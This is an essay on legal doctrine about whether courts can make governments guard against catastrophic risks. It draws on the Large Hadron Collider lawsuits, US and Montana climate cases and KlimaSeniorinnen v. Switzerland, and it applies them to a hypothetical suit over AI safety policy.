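Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008, without a lawyer. No American law set safety standards for colliders, so they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act. It requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, and Wagner and Sancho argued that the agencies owed the public such a statement before the collider started up.

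The US District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), dismissed the suit because the collider was not a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act. Judge Helen Gillmor considered how much of the funding and control was American. The United States had spent $531 million, about 9 per cent of the construction cost, and an earlier court had found 10 per cent too little. It had helped build 38 of the roughly 1,890 magnets. It could send an observer to CERN's council but had no vote. Gillmor wrote that the scientific debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she held that Congress had not passed the Act to let a federal court settle it.

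The government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing. As Ashley Tan recounts in a law-journal blog, it argued in part that the injury was not personal to Sancho, since the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. Gillmor did not rule on this.

A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, did rule on standing in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), but for other reasons. Three of its judges applied the *Lujan* test, and Wagner failed every part of it. An injury requires a credible threat of harm, and they held that Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". He was claiming a right to a procedure, for which the *Lujan* test is more lenient, but he still needed an injury of his own, as the neighbour of the planned dam does.

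Causation failed because CERN owned and ran the collider. The judges wrote that the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the U.S. government's failure to prepare an environmental impact statement. Redressability failed because Wagner had never properly served CERN with the suit, so no order would bind it. In a brief for a group of physicists, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) added that CERN would continue without American money. Justice Scalia had made a similar point about the project in Sri Lanka.

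The decision is weak authority against the resident. It is three pages long and is not binding precedent, and the judges dealt with the injury in a few sentences without examining the physics. They did not hold that a risk of extinction can never give someone standing, or explain what would make such a threat credible.

### The German duty to protect life

A German claimant starts with an advantage, because Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives everyone a right to life. In a 1975 judgment on abortion, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must protect life as well as refrain from attacking it. German lawyers call this duty to protect a *Schutzpflicht*. According to the legal scholar Christian Starck, it applies to legislators and officials and guides judges. Someone whom the state has failed to protect can bring a constitutional complaint, so the state owes the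 duty to that person.

The duty leaves the government wide choice in how to fulfil it. In 1977, kidnappers held the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer and demanded the release of prisoners. His family asked for a court order requiring the government to give in. The German Federal Constitutional Court (1977) affirmed that the state must "protect every human life" but refused to make the order, and the kidnappers murdered Schleyer days later.

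The Constitutional Court applied the duty to a technological risk in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). A farmer who lived within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, had challenged its licence. A lower court thought parliament should have written more specific rules for such reactors, but the Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It read the Act as requiring that the worse a possible accident was, the less likely it had to be. The Act didn't demand absolute certainty, so people had to live with some residual risk. Where reasonable doubt remained about a danger, the whole state had to make every effort to recognise the danger in time. But the judges would not replace the politicians' assessment with their own, because the law gave them no criteria for doing so.

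A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, went to court to make Germany use its rights as a CERN member to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. As a member, Germany had a vote on CERN's council, which the United States did not. Lower courts rejected her request in 2008, and the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take up her complaint on 18 February 2010.

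Someone worried about AI would still welcome parts of the court's reasoning, which set out state duties unlike any the Ninth Circuit recognised. The court wrote that when a scientific project might cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" extent, the state of science and technology must practically exclude that outcome. If there is an understandable way for the disaster to happen, and scientists are discussing it or can't completely rule it out, the state must take precautions. If the state is itself taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

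But a claimant must first make a coherent case that the danger exists, and the court asked a good deal of her:

- She has to explain how the project could cause the disaster, in a way that others can check independently.
- She has to argue at the level of the scientific field and deal with attempts to refute her. A general distrust of physics is not enough, and neither are supporting ideas that contradict the field's accepted knowledge.
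- She can't simply repeat an isolated warning and demand that the government disprove it.
- She has to show that the state took no precautions, or that its precautions were obviously unsuitable or completely inadequate.

This claimant relied partly on ideas about an "atto-quasar" and superfluidity that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out even in outline. Her argument was also circular, because her evidence that the experiment was dangerous was the disasters she thought it might cause. A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quoted the court as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

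The size of the alleged disaster didn't excuse her from making that argument. Otherwise, the court reasoned, anyone could block a research project by inventing a catastrophe to fit it. The court distinguished the nuclear cases because nobody in them had disputed that radioactivity kills, only whether engineers could contain it. Most scientists who had studied the collider thought the disaster impossible, and the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The government was entitled to follow the majority after looking into the risk, and the judges would not decide a scientific controversy.

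The ruling therefore offers less protection than it first appears to. A disaster that scientists are "discussing" can trigger the state's duty to protect, but the government has the first say on which discussions are serious. The court also left open whether the duty applies when the danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs.

Two other suits ended sooner. A Swiss court dismissed a claim against CERN in 2008 because a treaty gives the laboratory immunity in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing a request for emergency measures and gave no reasons.

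### Judging the experts instead of the physics

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the American law professor Eric Johnson recounts these attempts and worries about what they mean for the law. If judges always decline such cases, the scientists who want to run an experiment become the final judges of its safety, but if judges stop every experiment they can't understand, objectors can use the courts to halt any complicated research. Johnson looked for an approach that would avoid both outcomes.

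Johnson did not think a judge could check the physics, and he found cost-benefit analysis of little help. The American judge Richard Posner had tried it for an earlier collider on Long Island. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion and the project's benefits at $250 million a year, and he calculated a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the annual benefits to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, guesses he considered just as reasonable, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

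Johnson proposed that judges examine how the experts had concluded that the collider was safe. An American court can sometimes halt an activity before trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. Judges could look for serious questions in four places.

Courts could begin with the theory behind the assurance that the collider is safe, which deserves less trust if it is new or keeps changing. In 1999, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001, theorists had shown that the collider might, if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that any such black hole would evaporate, but a 2004 paper questioned the theory behind that claim. The 2008 reviewers still expected evaporation, but they added the argument from dense stars in case it didn't happen.

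A judge could also ask how likely it is that the work contains a mistake. Johnson took this point from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound, so the full probability of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion risk of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the risk they calculated. Ord and colleagues point to such a flaw in an argument central to the safety assessment of the Long Island collider.

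Judges know more about Johnson's other two subjects, group psychology and conflicts of interest. They could order CERN to hand over documents, and could question its staff under oath to learn whether people with doubts had kept quiet. They could also ask who wrote the safety papers. One paper on the Long Island collider had four authors, three of whom planned to run experiments there. The four described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000, under one set of assumptions, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised the paper, they lowered the figure to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

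Johnson shows that a judge without a physics degree could assess an assurance of safety. He is less convincing on how to turn away baseless suits, although he saw the danger and wrote of frivolous objectors using courts as "marionettes". Almost every ambitious project involves new theory, expensive commitments and experts who want it to succeed, so almost all of them would fail some part of his test. Even if a safety argument is probably flawed, the risk of disaster may still be tiny, because P(disaster if flawed) in the formula may be tiny.

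A court could reduce this problem by first requiring the plaintiffs to describe a coherent mechanism for the harm, as the German court did, and only then asking Johnson's questions about the experts' reassurance. It could also order a review instead of a shutdown. Johnson cites a physicist's suggestion that one independent team assess an experiment objectively while another tries to prove it dangerous. A baseless suit that led to such a review would waste some money and a few months, but it wouldn't end the research.

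### When the builders admit the danger

Johnson listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might lead to the next such case. CERN insisted that its collider was safe, but in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People suing AI companies now quote such warnings.

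AI developers also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, which was that collisions at the collider's energies had occurred in nature for billions of years. Frontier models don't occur in nature, so a developer has to rely on its own tests and safeguards. Johnson's questions apply directly to those, especially when the employees who assess a model hope to release it. The admission would not make his questions unnecessary, because a company can warn that future AI systems might kill everyone and still consistently say that this year's model is safe enough to sell.

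In Germany, the admission would help a claimant most at the stage where the woman from Zurich failed. The warning would no longer be isolated, and the government would find it harder to say that the people who know the technology best have ruled out a disaster. The case would look more like *Kalkar*, where the danger was acknowledged and the dispute was about whether it could be controlled. The claimant would still have to explain how a model could cause the catastrophe, because the one-sentence statement doesn't describe a mechanism. She would then have to show that the state's precautions were completely inadequate, and the government would point to the EU AI Act. The German court gives the state so much freedom in choosing precautions that even a law with serious weaknesses could be enough.

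Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the AI companies' admission that a catastrophe could happen bears mainly on injury. A court would find it much harder to dismiss the danger as one person's speculation when the companies creating it have warned of it themselves. But a court that requires a "certainly impending" injury can still reply that nobody knows whether or when the catastrophe will happen.

The admission does not help the resident show causation or redressability, but other facts about AI do. Several leading developers are American companies, so Congress and federal agencies could regulate them but could never regulate CERN, and an order that led to binding rules might reduce her risk. She would still need a law that obliges the government to act. The National Environmental Policy Act probably would not require action when a private company releases a model without federal money or a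 federal permit, and in 2023 Congress amended it to exclude projects with little federal funding or control.

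## Juliana v. United States and the constitutional right to government protection

A German who fears a dangerous technology can invoke the state's constitutional duty to protect life, but a US resident has no equivalent. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life or liberty "without due process of law". The Supreme Court treats this as a limit on what officials may do to people, not a duty to protect people from each other.

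### The rule and its exceptions

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago* (1989). Joshua DeShaney was a boy in Wisconsin whose father beat him. County social workers heard about the abuse over two years. They took Joshua into custody for a few days, returned him to his father, and then noted new injuries on their visits without removing him. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

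Joshua and his mother sued the county for failing to protect him, and the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three. The Court accepted that officials may have known of the dangers Joshua faced but held that the state "played no part in their creation" and had not made him more vulnerable to them.

There are two exceptions. A state must keep the people it locks up reasonably safe, because they can't look after themselves. Lower courts derived the second exception, known as state-created danger, from the Supreme Court's remark about who had created the danger. In *Wood v. Ostrander* (1989), a state trooper arrested a drunk driver, had the car towed, and left the driver's passenger alone in a high-crime area at 2:30 a.m. She accepted a ride from a stranger, who raped her. The Ninth Circuit let her sue the trooper. The Supreme Court has never endorsed this exception, and the Fifth Circuit,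 which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has declined to adopt it.

A law that tells officials to act doesn't necessarily give anyone a right to make them do it. Colorado told its police that they "shall use every reasonable means to enforce" restraining orders. In 1999, Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of such an order. She contacted the police repeatedly that night, but they did nothing, and he murdered the girls. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that she had no constitutional entitlement to enforcement. Justice Scalia wrote that police keep some discretion even under laws like Colorado's, and that a duty to enforce the order would not necessarily have given her a personal right to enforcement. If an AI agency ignored a company's breach of a testing rule, the Constitution probably wouldn't entitle a resident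 to enforcement either, so she would need a statute that let her sue.

### The children's case

In August 2015, twenty-one people aged 8 to 19 sued the federal government in Oregon over climate change. An environmental group joined them, as did the climate scientist James Hansen on behalf of future generations. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Juliana v. United States* (2020), they accused the government of continuing to "permit, authorize, and subsidize" fossil fuels for decades after it knew the risks. They asked the court to declare that this violated the Constitution and to order the government to make a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

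To get around *DeShaney*, the plaintiffs mainly claimed that the government's own conduct was depriving them of a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They also relied on state-created danger and on the public trust doctrine, under which the state holds certain natural resources for the public. (A plaintiff in Hawaii has since tried to apply that doctrine to AI.) In 2016 the trial judge, Ann Aiken, accepted that the right to such a climate exists. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the government had created a danger by failing to regulate other people's emissions, which is close to the argument the resident would make about AI companies.

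Aiken never held the trial. Chief Justice John Roberts paused the case ten days before the trial was due to start in October 2018, and the government then won permission to appeal early.

The plaintiffs did much better on standing than Walter Wagner had in his suit over the collider. In January 2020, three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that they had shown injury. Jaime B. said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home on the Navajo Reservation, and floods had repeatedly driven Levi D. from his home on the coast. The government objected that climate change affects everyone, but the judges answered that the number of victims doesn't matter if each injury is concrete and personal.

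The plaintiffs also had enough evidence of causation to go to trial. The United States produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012 and still produced about 15 per cent. About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where nobody can drill or mine without the government's permission.

The case failed on redressability by two votes to one. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for the majority, asked whether an order would help the plaintiffs and whether a court had the power to make it. He doubted it would help much, because the plaintiffs' own experts said that ending every challenged federal programme would not stop the damage, and that preventing it would require transforming the country's energy system.

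Hurwitz was more certain that the court lacked the power to order a remedy. Any effective plan would involve choices such as how much to spend on public transport and how fast to switch to renewable energy, and he held that the Constitution leaves those choices to elected politicians. A judge would then have to supervise the plan for decades. The experts had named 350 parts per million as a safe level of carbon dioxide, but Hurwitz saw no way for a court to achieve it except by ordering the government to make a plan. He concluded "reluctantly" that the plaintiffs had to take their case to the politicians and the voters.

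Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid approached. In her view, the Constitution does not allow the government to destroy the nation wilfully, and a court can enforce that limit without deciding the best level of pollution control. She argued that an order didn't have to solve climate change, because even a delay would be worth having if the world was close to a point of no return. She pointed out that federal courts had desegregated thousands of schools and forced California to overhaul its prisons, which also took years and involved many policy choices.

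The majority's reply to Staton is a problem for anyone worried about an AI catastrophe, and a government lawyer would certainly quote it. Hurwitz doubted that anyone would have standing to enforce a right to the nation's survival, because its dissolution "would be felt by all citizens equally". Read literally, this would let a person sue over a flooded house but not over the end of the country. However, the remark was not necessary to the decision, and it concerned the loss of a republic. In a disaster that killed her, the resident would lose her life as well as her government, and under *Lujan* a death is still a personal injury when other people die too.

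The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration. Aiken allowed the change in 2023, but in May 2024 the Ninth Circuit granted the government a writ of mandamus ordering her to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2025, almost ten years after it began. The government had not seriously disputed the science, and no court decided whether the government had violated the plaintiffs' rights.

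### A win in Montana

Our Children's Trust, the non-profit law firm behind *Juliana*, won a similar case in Montana's state courts. The state's constitution gives people a right to "a clean and healthful environment" and requires the state to maintain one. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. They won at trial in 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court affirmed the decision six to one in December 2024. The courts held that the constitutional right includes a stable climate (Drugmand, 2026, *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*).

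The plaintiffs could point to a right in the constitution's text, so they didn't have to persuade judges to infer one from the words "life" and "liberty". The remedy was also much simpler. In 2021 the trial judge dismissed their request for a plan to cut Montana's emissions, which left a request to strike down one statute. A court can do that without supervising anyone. The simpler remedy also achieved less, since officials who have considered a mine's emissions may still approve the mine.

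The resident would have trouble finding a similar text for AI. California's constitution lists "obtaining safety" among people's inalienable rights, and it separately gives pupils and school staff a right to safe schools. But in *Leger v. Stockton Unified School District* (1988), a state appeals court held that a boy attacked at school couldn't claim damages under the safe schools clause, because it contained no rules for enforcing the right. The vaguer right to safety would probably be less useful to someone complaining about untested software. Montana has moved the other way on AI with its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which makes it harder for the state to restrict private computing.

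### Lighthiser v. Trump

In 2025, 22 young people, some of them former plaintiffs in *Juliana* and *Held*, sued over three executive orders in which President Trump told federal agencies to promote fossil fuels. They tried to avoid the problems that defeated *Juliana* by challenging only these orders instead of fifty years of policy, and by asking a judge to block the orders rather than require a plan. One of their six claims was state-created danger.

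In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2025), Judge Dana Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana heard two days of evidence. One expert estimated that the orders would add 205 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2027. The government's lawyers replied that this was less than 1 per cent of the world's emissions. Christensen still found injury and causation, and thought that stopping the orders would probably help the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court had recently let fuel companies challenge vehicle rules because even one extra dollar of revenue would count as redress, and Christensen reasoned that preventing 205 million tonnes of emissions should also count.

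He dismissed the case anyway, "reluctantly", because he couldn't see how to enforce the order the plaintiffs wanted. He would have had to examine every climate-related decision that a dozen agencies had made since January 2025 and determine whether it carried out the president's orders. Some decisions cited one of those orders along with other legal authority, and some didn't mention them at all.

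In June, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). Its three judges held that the plaintiffs had also failed to show causation, because agencies might have taken the same steps without the president's orders. They left the question of injury open, and their ruling is not binding precedent. Our Children's Trust replied in *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) that the plaintiffs had never asked judges to manage energy policy, only to decide whether the orders were constitutional, as courts often do. That is a fair answer about the orders themselves, but it is less convincing about an injunction that would also have covered staff cuts, research grants and the wording of government websites.

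On 10 August the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. None of its judges had wanted a rehearing, as Clark (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*.

Most of the young people have since brought another, narrower case. On 16 November, a group of 21 children and young adults, aged 1 to 27, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal in September of most of a 2024 rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants. Drugmand reports that 16 of the 21 had been plaintiffs in the earlier case. The new case, *Lighthiser v. EPA*, is at an early stage. It should avoid the problem of supervision, since a court can set aside a single repeal without supervising the agency afterward. It is also closer to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court heard a state's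 challenge to the agency's refusal to regulate. The petitioners still have to show that the repeal harms them and that it violates their rights to life and liberty.

### Whether judges should order regulation at all

The judges in *Juliana* and *Lighthiser* were drawing on an old worry about what courts do well. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described it in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He called some problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. In one of his examples, a collector leaves her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which museum gets which. A Renoir's value to either museum depends on what else it receives, so a judge can't allocate the paintings one at a time.

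Changing one part of AI regulation can affect many others. Suppose a court ordered safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Some developers would train models just below the limit, and others might release theirs abroad first. Few people can run good tests, so some would have to leave other work, perhaps checking medical software. The hospitals that relied on that work wouldn't be in court to object.

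Fuller admitted that almost every case is polycentric to some degree. The legal scholar Jeff King developed this point in a 2008 article, using tax law as his example. A ruling on one company's deduction changes how thousands of others arrange their affairs and how much revenue the government collects, yet nobody thinks judges should stay out of tax cases. Fuller's argument therefore seems to support narrow orders more than refusing to hear the case.

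Jeremy Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) objects on grounds of democracy rather than competence. People who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights require, and they need a fair way to decide. Every adult has an equal vote in an election, but when judges disagree, they settle the matter by a vote that nobody else can join. On this view, if the resident can't persuade Congress to require AI tests, she shouldn't be able to get them by persuading five justices.

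Waldron argued against courts overruling legislatures, and he assumed a legislature in reasonable working order. He did not object in the same way to judicial review of presidents and agencies. His argument therefore counts heavily against asking a court to make Congress pass a law, but much less against a suit like *Lighthiser*. It is also weaker against claims by people who cannot vote, which included most of the *Juliana* plaintiffs when they sued.

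Defenders of such suits answer that a court can help without writing the rules, by declaring that the government is violating the Constitution. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), four Supreme Court justices were willing to assume that federal officials would probably respect such a declaration. The Ninth Circuit has rejected this argument in three climate cases, reasoning that a declaration alone wouldn't reduce anyone's injuries. That objection is reasonable when nobody can say what obeying the declaration would involve, but it is weaker when a court declares one particular repeal unlawful, because officials would then know exactly what to do.

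A court could also order a plan and let the government write it. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce crowding in its prisons to 137.5 per cent of their capacity within two years, but the state chose how. Hurwitz replied in *Juliana* that a judge must eventually decide whether the plan is good enough. A judge can check a prison plan by counting prisoners, and the climate plaintiffs at least had their target of 350 parts per million. AI has no comparable number. The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

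Even without a numerical standard, a court can ask whether the government's approach omits something it obviously should include. In *Grootboom* (2000), South Africa's Constitutional Court declared the state's housing programme unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need, and left the government to design a better one. Such an order may do little for the person who brings the case. Irene Grootboom, the lead claimant, was still waiting for a house when she died in 2008.

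Alon Harel defends courts on different grounds in *Why Law Matters* (2014). He argues that someone who believes the state has violated her rights is entitled to a hearing, in which she can present her complaint, receive a reasoned answer and have somebody genuinely reconsider the matter. He doesn't claim that judges make better decisions than politicians, but writing to a member of Congress doesn't give her a hearing, because the member is free to ignore the letter. Eva Lighthiser, the lead plaintiff in both cases that carry her name, made much the same complaint about the Ninth Circuit, saying in a statement quoted by Drugmand that it "sent us away without deciding whether the government was violating" their rights.

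Harel's argument is persuasive about *Juliana*, where the plaintiffs had a large body of evidence that no court ever tested at trial. It would be harder to apply to everyone who fears a new technology, since courts can't hold a trial for each of them. Courts could decide who gets a hearing by requiring claimants to first explain coherently how the disaster would happen, as the German court did in the collider case.

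### AI policy as a state-created danger

Nobody appears to have sued the US government on the theory that its AI policy is a state-created danger, so the resident's chances depend on analogies with older cases. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Hawaii, she would have to prove that officials' own actions exposed her to an actual, particularised danger that she would not otherwise have faced. She would also have to show that the injury was foreseeable and that officials were deliberately indifferent to a known danger, not merely careless.

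She might begin with the government's promotion of AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. The administration has also offered federal land for AI data centres, much as earlier governments leased land for coal mines.

The revocation probably doesn't help the resident because of *DeShaney*. The county had once taken Joshua into custody, but the Supreme Court held that returning him left him no worse off than if it had never acted. A government that withdraws its own safety rule could make the same argument. The companies would build powerful models even without the land. In *Jones v. Reynolds* (2006), police officers came across an illegal drag race and let it go ahead, and a car killed a spectator. A federal appeals court held that the officers hadn't created the danger, because the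 race would have happened even if they hadn't come. The resident would need evidence that federal help made a dangerous model more likely, or led to its release sooner and with fewer safeguards.

A plaintiff has a better argument in some circumstances when the government buys AI. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. The spending alone doesn't put a plaintiff in danger. But suppose a veterans' hospital used a model to set drug doses after its doctors had warned that the model made serious mistakes, and a patient died. The government itself would have exposed the patient to danger, and the warnings would be evidence that officials knew about it. An order to stop using the model would also be easy to enforce.

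Blocking state safety laws is the government action that most resembles making people less safe than they would otherwise have been. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The closest precedent is *Ross v. United States* (1990). After a 12-year-old boy fell into Lake Michigan, a sheriff's deputy ordered volunteers, including scuba divers, to stay out of the water. County policy allowed only official divers to attempt a rescue, and the boy died. A federal appeals court let his mother sue the county because preventing other people from helping is different from failing to help.

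The resident could argue that California was trying to rescue her and the federal government stopped it. The government would reply that a presidential order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law is invalid, and if it succeeds, the resident has lost a protection that the state had no power to give her. If Congress overrode the state law instead, she would have to argue that the Constitution forbids Congress to do so, and *DeShaney* offers little support for that argument. She would also have to prove that the state law would have prevented the harm, and a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans might not have.

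For a catastrophic risk, the hardest element to prove would be that the danger was particularised. Foreseeability and knowledge are easier to prove now that the heads of the leading companies have themselves warned of extinction. The government could, however, cite its voluntary reviews of new models as evidence that it isn't indifferent.

In two 2023 decisions, the Ninth Circuit treated a danger to the general public differently from a danger to an identifiable group. In *Sinclair v. City of Seattle*, police had abandoned a station in 2020 and protesters had taken over several blocks around it, with barriers and toilets supplied by the city. A gunman killed a 19-year-old there. The judges accepted that the city had helped create a danger and had been deliberately indifferent to it, but the victim's mother lost because the danger threatened everyone who entered the area. In *Polanco v. Diaz*,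 officials had moved 122 prisoners from a prison with a Covid-19 outbreak to San Quentin, which had no cases, and a guard there caught the disease and died. The court let his family's claim proceed because the officials had endangered an identifiable group, the people who worked at San Quentin.

The hospital's patients would be like the guards at San Quentin. A resident who fears that a frontier model will kill millions is in a worse position than the mother in Seattle, whose son had at least gone to a specific area of a few blocks. If she sued now, before any disaster, she would also face the Ninth Circuit's rulings in *Juliana* and *Lighthiser* on what a court can order. Her best chance would be to wait for one identifiable decision and challenge it, as the young people have done in *Lighthiser v. EPA*. Trump's December 2025 order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider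 a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A court could strike down such a rule without taking charge of AI policy, and she might not need a constitutional claim, because she could argue that Congress never gave the commission that power.

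## KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland and the human right to protective laws

Joshua DeShaney would probably have won his case in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states and requires them to "secure" its rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that a state can breach the Convention by failing to act while someone else causes harm. In *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001), it ruled in favour of four children whom social workers had left with neglectful and abusive parents for more than four years.

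A claim about AI safety would rely mainly on Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention. Article 2 requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. Article 8 protects private life, family life and the home, and the Court also applies it to pollution that seriously affects people's health or quality of life. The Court interprets both articles as imposing positive obligations on states.

### Known attackers and dangerous activities

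In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the Court explained when a state must protect someone from a particular attacker. A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and over about a year the police learned of several worrying incidents. In March 1988 the teacher shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The Court held that a state violates Article 2 if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it, but that this duty must not put an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police. The Osmans lost on this point because the Court was not persuaded that the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

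The *Osman* test could help a woman who told the police that her former husband was using a chatbot to plan her murder. It is of little use to someone who fears an untested frontier model, because the risk isn't specific to her and she can't show that it is immediate.

She would do better to rely on *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with his family in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane from the tip could explode, but nobody installed a system to vent the gas. The methane exploded in April 1993, and the waste buried nearby houses and killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

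The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, even though nobody could have predicted which residents would die or when. It ruled that when an activity may endanger life, the state must have laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter the threat. For dangerous industrial activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and the public must be able to find out about the risks. The state must also respond properly to any deaths. The Court found a further violation because a Turkish court had fined two mayors less than €10 each and suspended the fines.

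*Öneryıldız* gives people near a dangerous activity a claim to protective rules and to officials who apply them. But by the time of the judgment the danger was beyond dispute, and the authorities had received a specific warning. People worried about AI would be asking for rules before any disaster, on behalf of a much larger group.

### The Swiss women's claim

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court considered climate change, a danger that affects everybody. The case is named after a Swiss association ("women climate seniors") whose members had an average age of 73, according to the environmental law charity ClientEarth. In 2016 the association and four individual women asked the Swiss government to make deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. They argued that heatwaves were especially likely to kill older women. The environment department refused to consider the merits of the request, and the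 Swiss courts dismissed their appeals. In 2020 the country's highest court held that climate change did not yet affect the women's rights seriously enough for them to sue.

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide how its victim requirement applied to a complaint about climate change. If everyone affected by climate change counted as a victim, almost anybody could ask judges to change national policy, but too narrow a definition could leave no one able to challenge a government's plain failure to protect people.

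The Court required individual applicants both to be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and to have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. It called this threshold "especially high", and all four women failed to meet it. The Court accepted that heat affected their health and quality of life, but they had not shown that they had critical medical conditions that heat could worsen and ordinary precautions could not relieve.

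The association did have standing. The Court held that an association may bring a climate case if it:

- is lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there;
- has the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people; and
- is genuinely qualified to represent people whose lives, health or well-being climate change threatens.

The association does not have to show that any of the people it represents would qualify as a victim. An American association, by contrast, normally has to identify at least one member who could have sued alone. The Court gave practical reasons, such as the cost and complexity of climate cases, and noted that future generations have no say in today's decisions.

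Strangely, the association won a case about people's health that perhaps none of its members could have brought. Tim Eicke, the British judge, thought the majority had exceeded its role and created something close to the public-interest suit that the Convention excludes. The majority's approach still limits access somewhat, and it lets one qualified organisation bring the evidence together instead of thousands of people each trying to prove that they are more vulnerable than their neighbours. But the Court developed these rules for climate change and did not give associations a general right to sue over public dangers.

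### What Switzerland had to do

Switzerland argued that it produced only a small share of the world's emissions. The Court replied that each state is responsible for its own share. The association did not have to prove that action by Switzerland would have prevented the harm, only that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. This standard is much easier to satisfy than the redressability test that the plaintiffs failed in *Juliana*, and closer to Judge Staton's dissent in that case.

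The Court ruled that a state must adopt rules capable of limiting climate change and apply them effectively. These rules should include a date for reaching net zero emissions, interim targets, and a carbon budget or another measure of how much the country may still emit. The authorities should also keep the targets up to date, show whether they are meeting them, and act in good time.

The margin of appreciation is the freedom European judges leave to governments. Here the Court allowed a narrow margin on whether to set adequate climate goals and a wide one on how to reach them. Switzerland could choose between a carbon tax and stricter building standards, for example, but it had to give climate change serious attention.

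The Swiss framework fell short even with this freedom. A 2011 law required emissions in 2020 to be 20 per cent below their 1990 level, but average emissions between 2013 and 2020 were about 11 per cent below it. Voters rejected a stronger law in a 2021 referendum, which left gaps in the rules for later years. Switzerland had also never quantified its remaining emissions. The Court found a violation of Article 8 by 16 votes to 1, according to the New Law Journal's *Swiss success in climate change claim* (2024). It also held unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court by failing to engage seriously with its claim. It did not decide whether Switzerland had violated the right to life.

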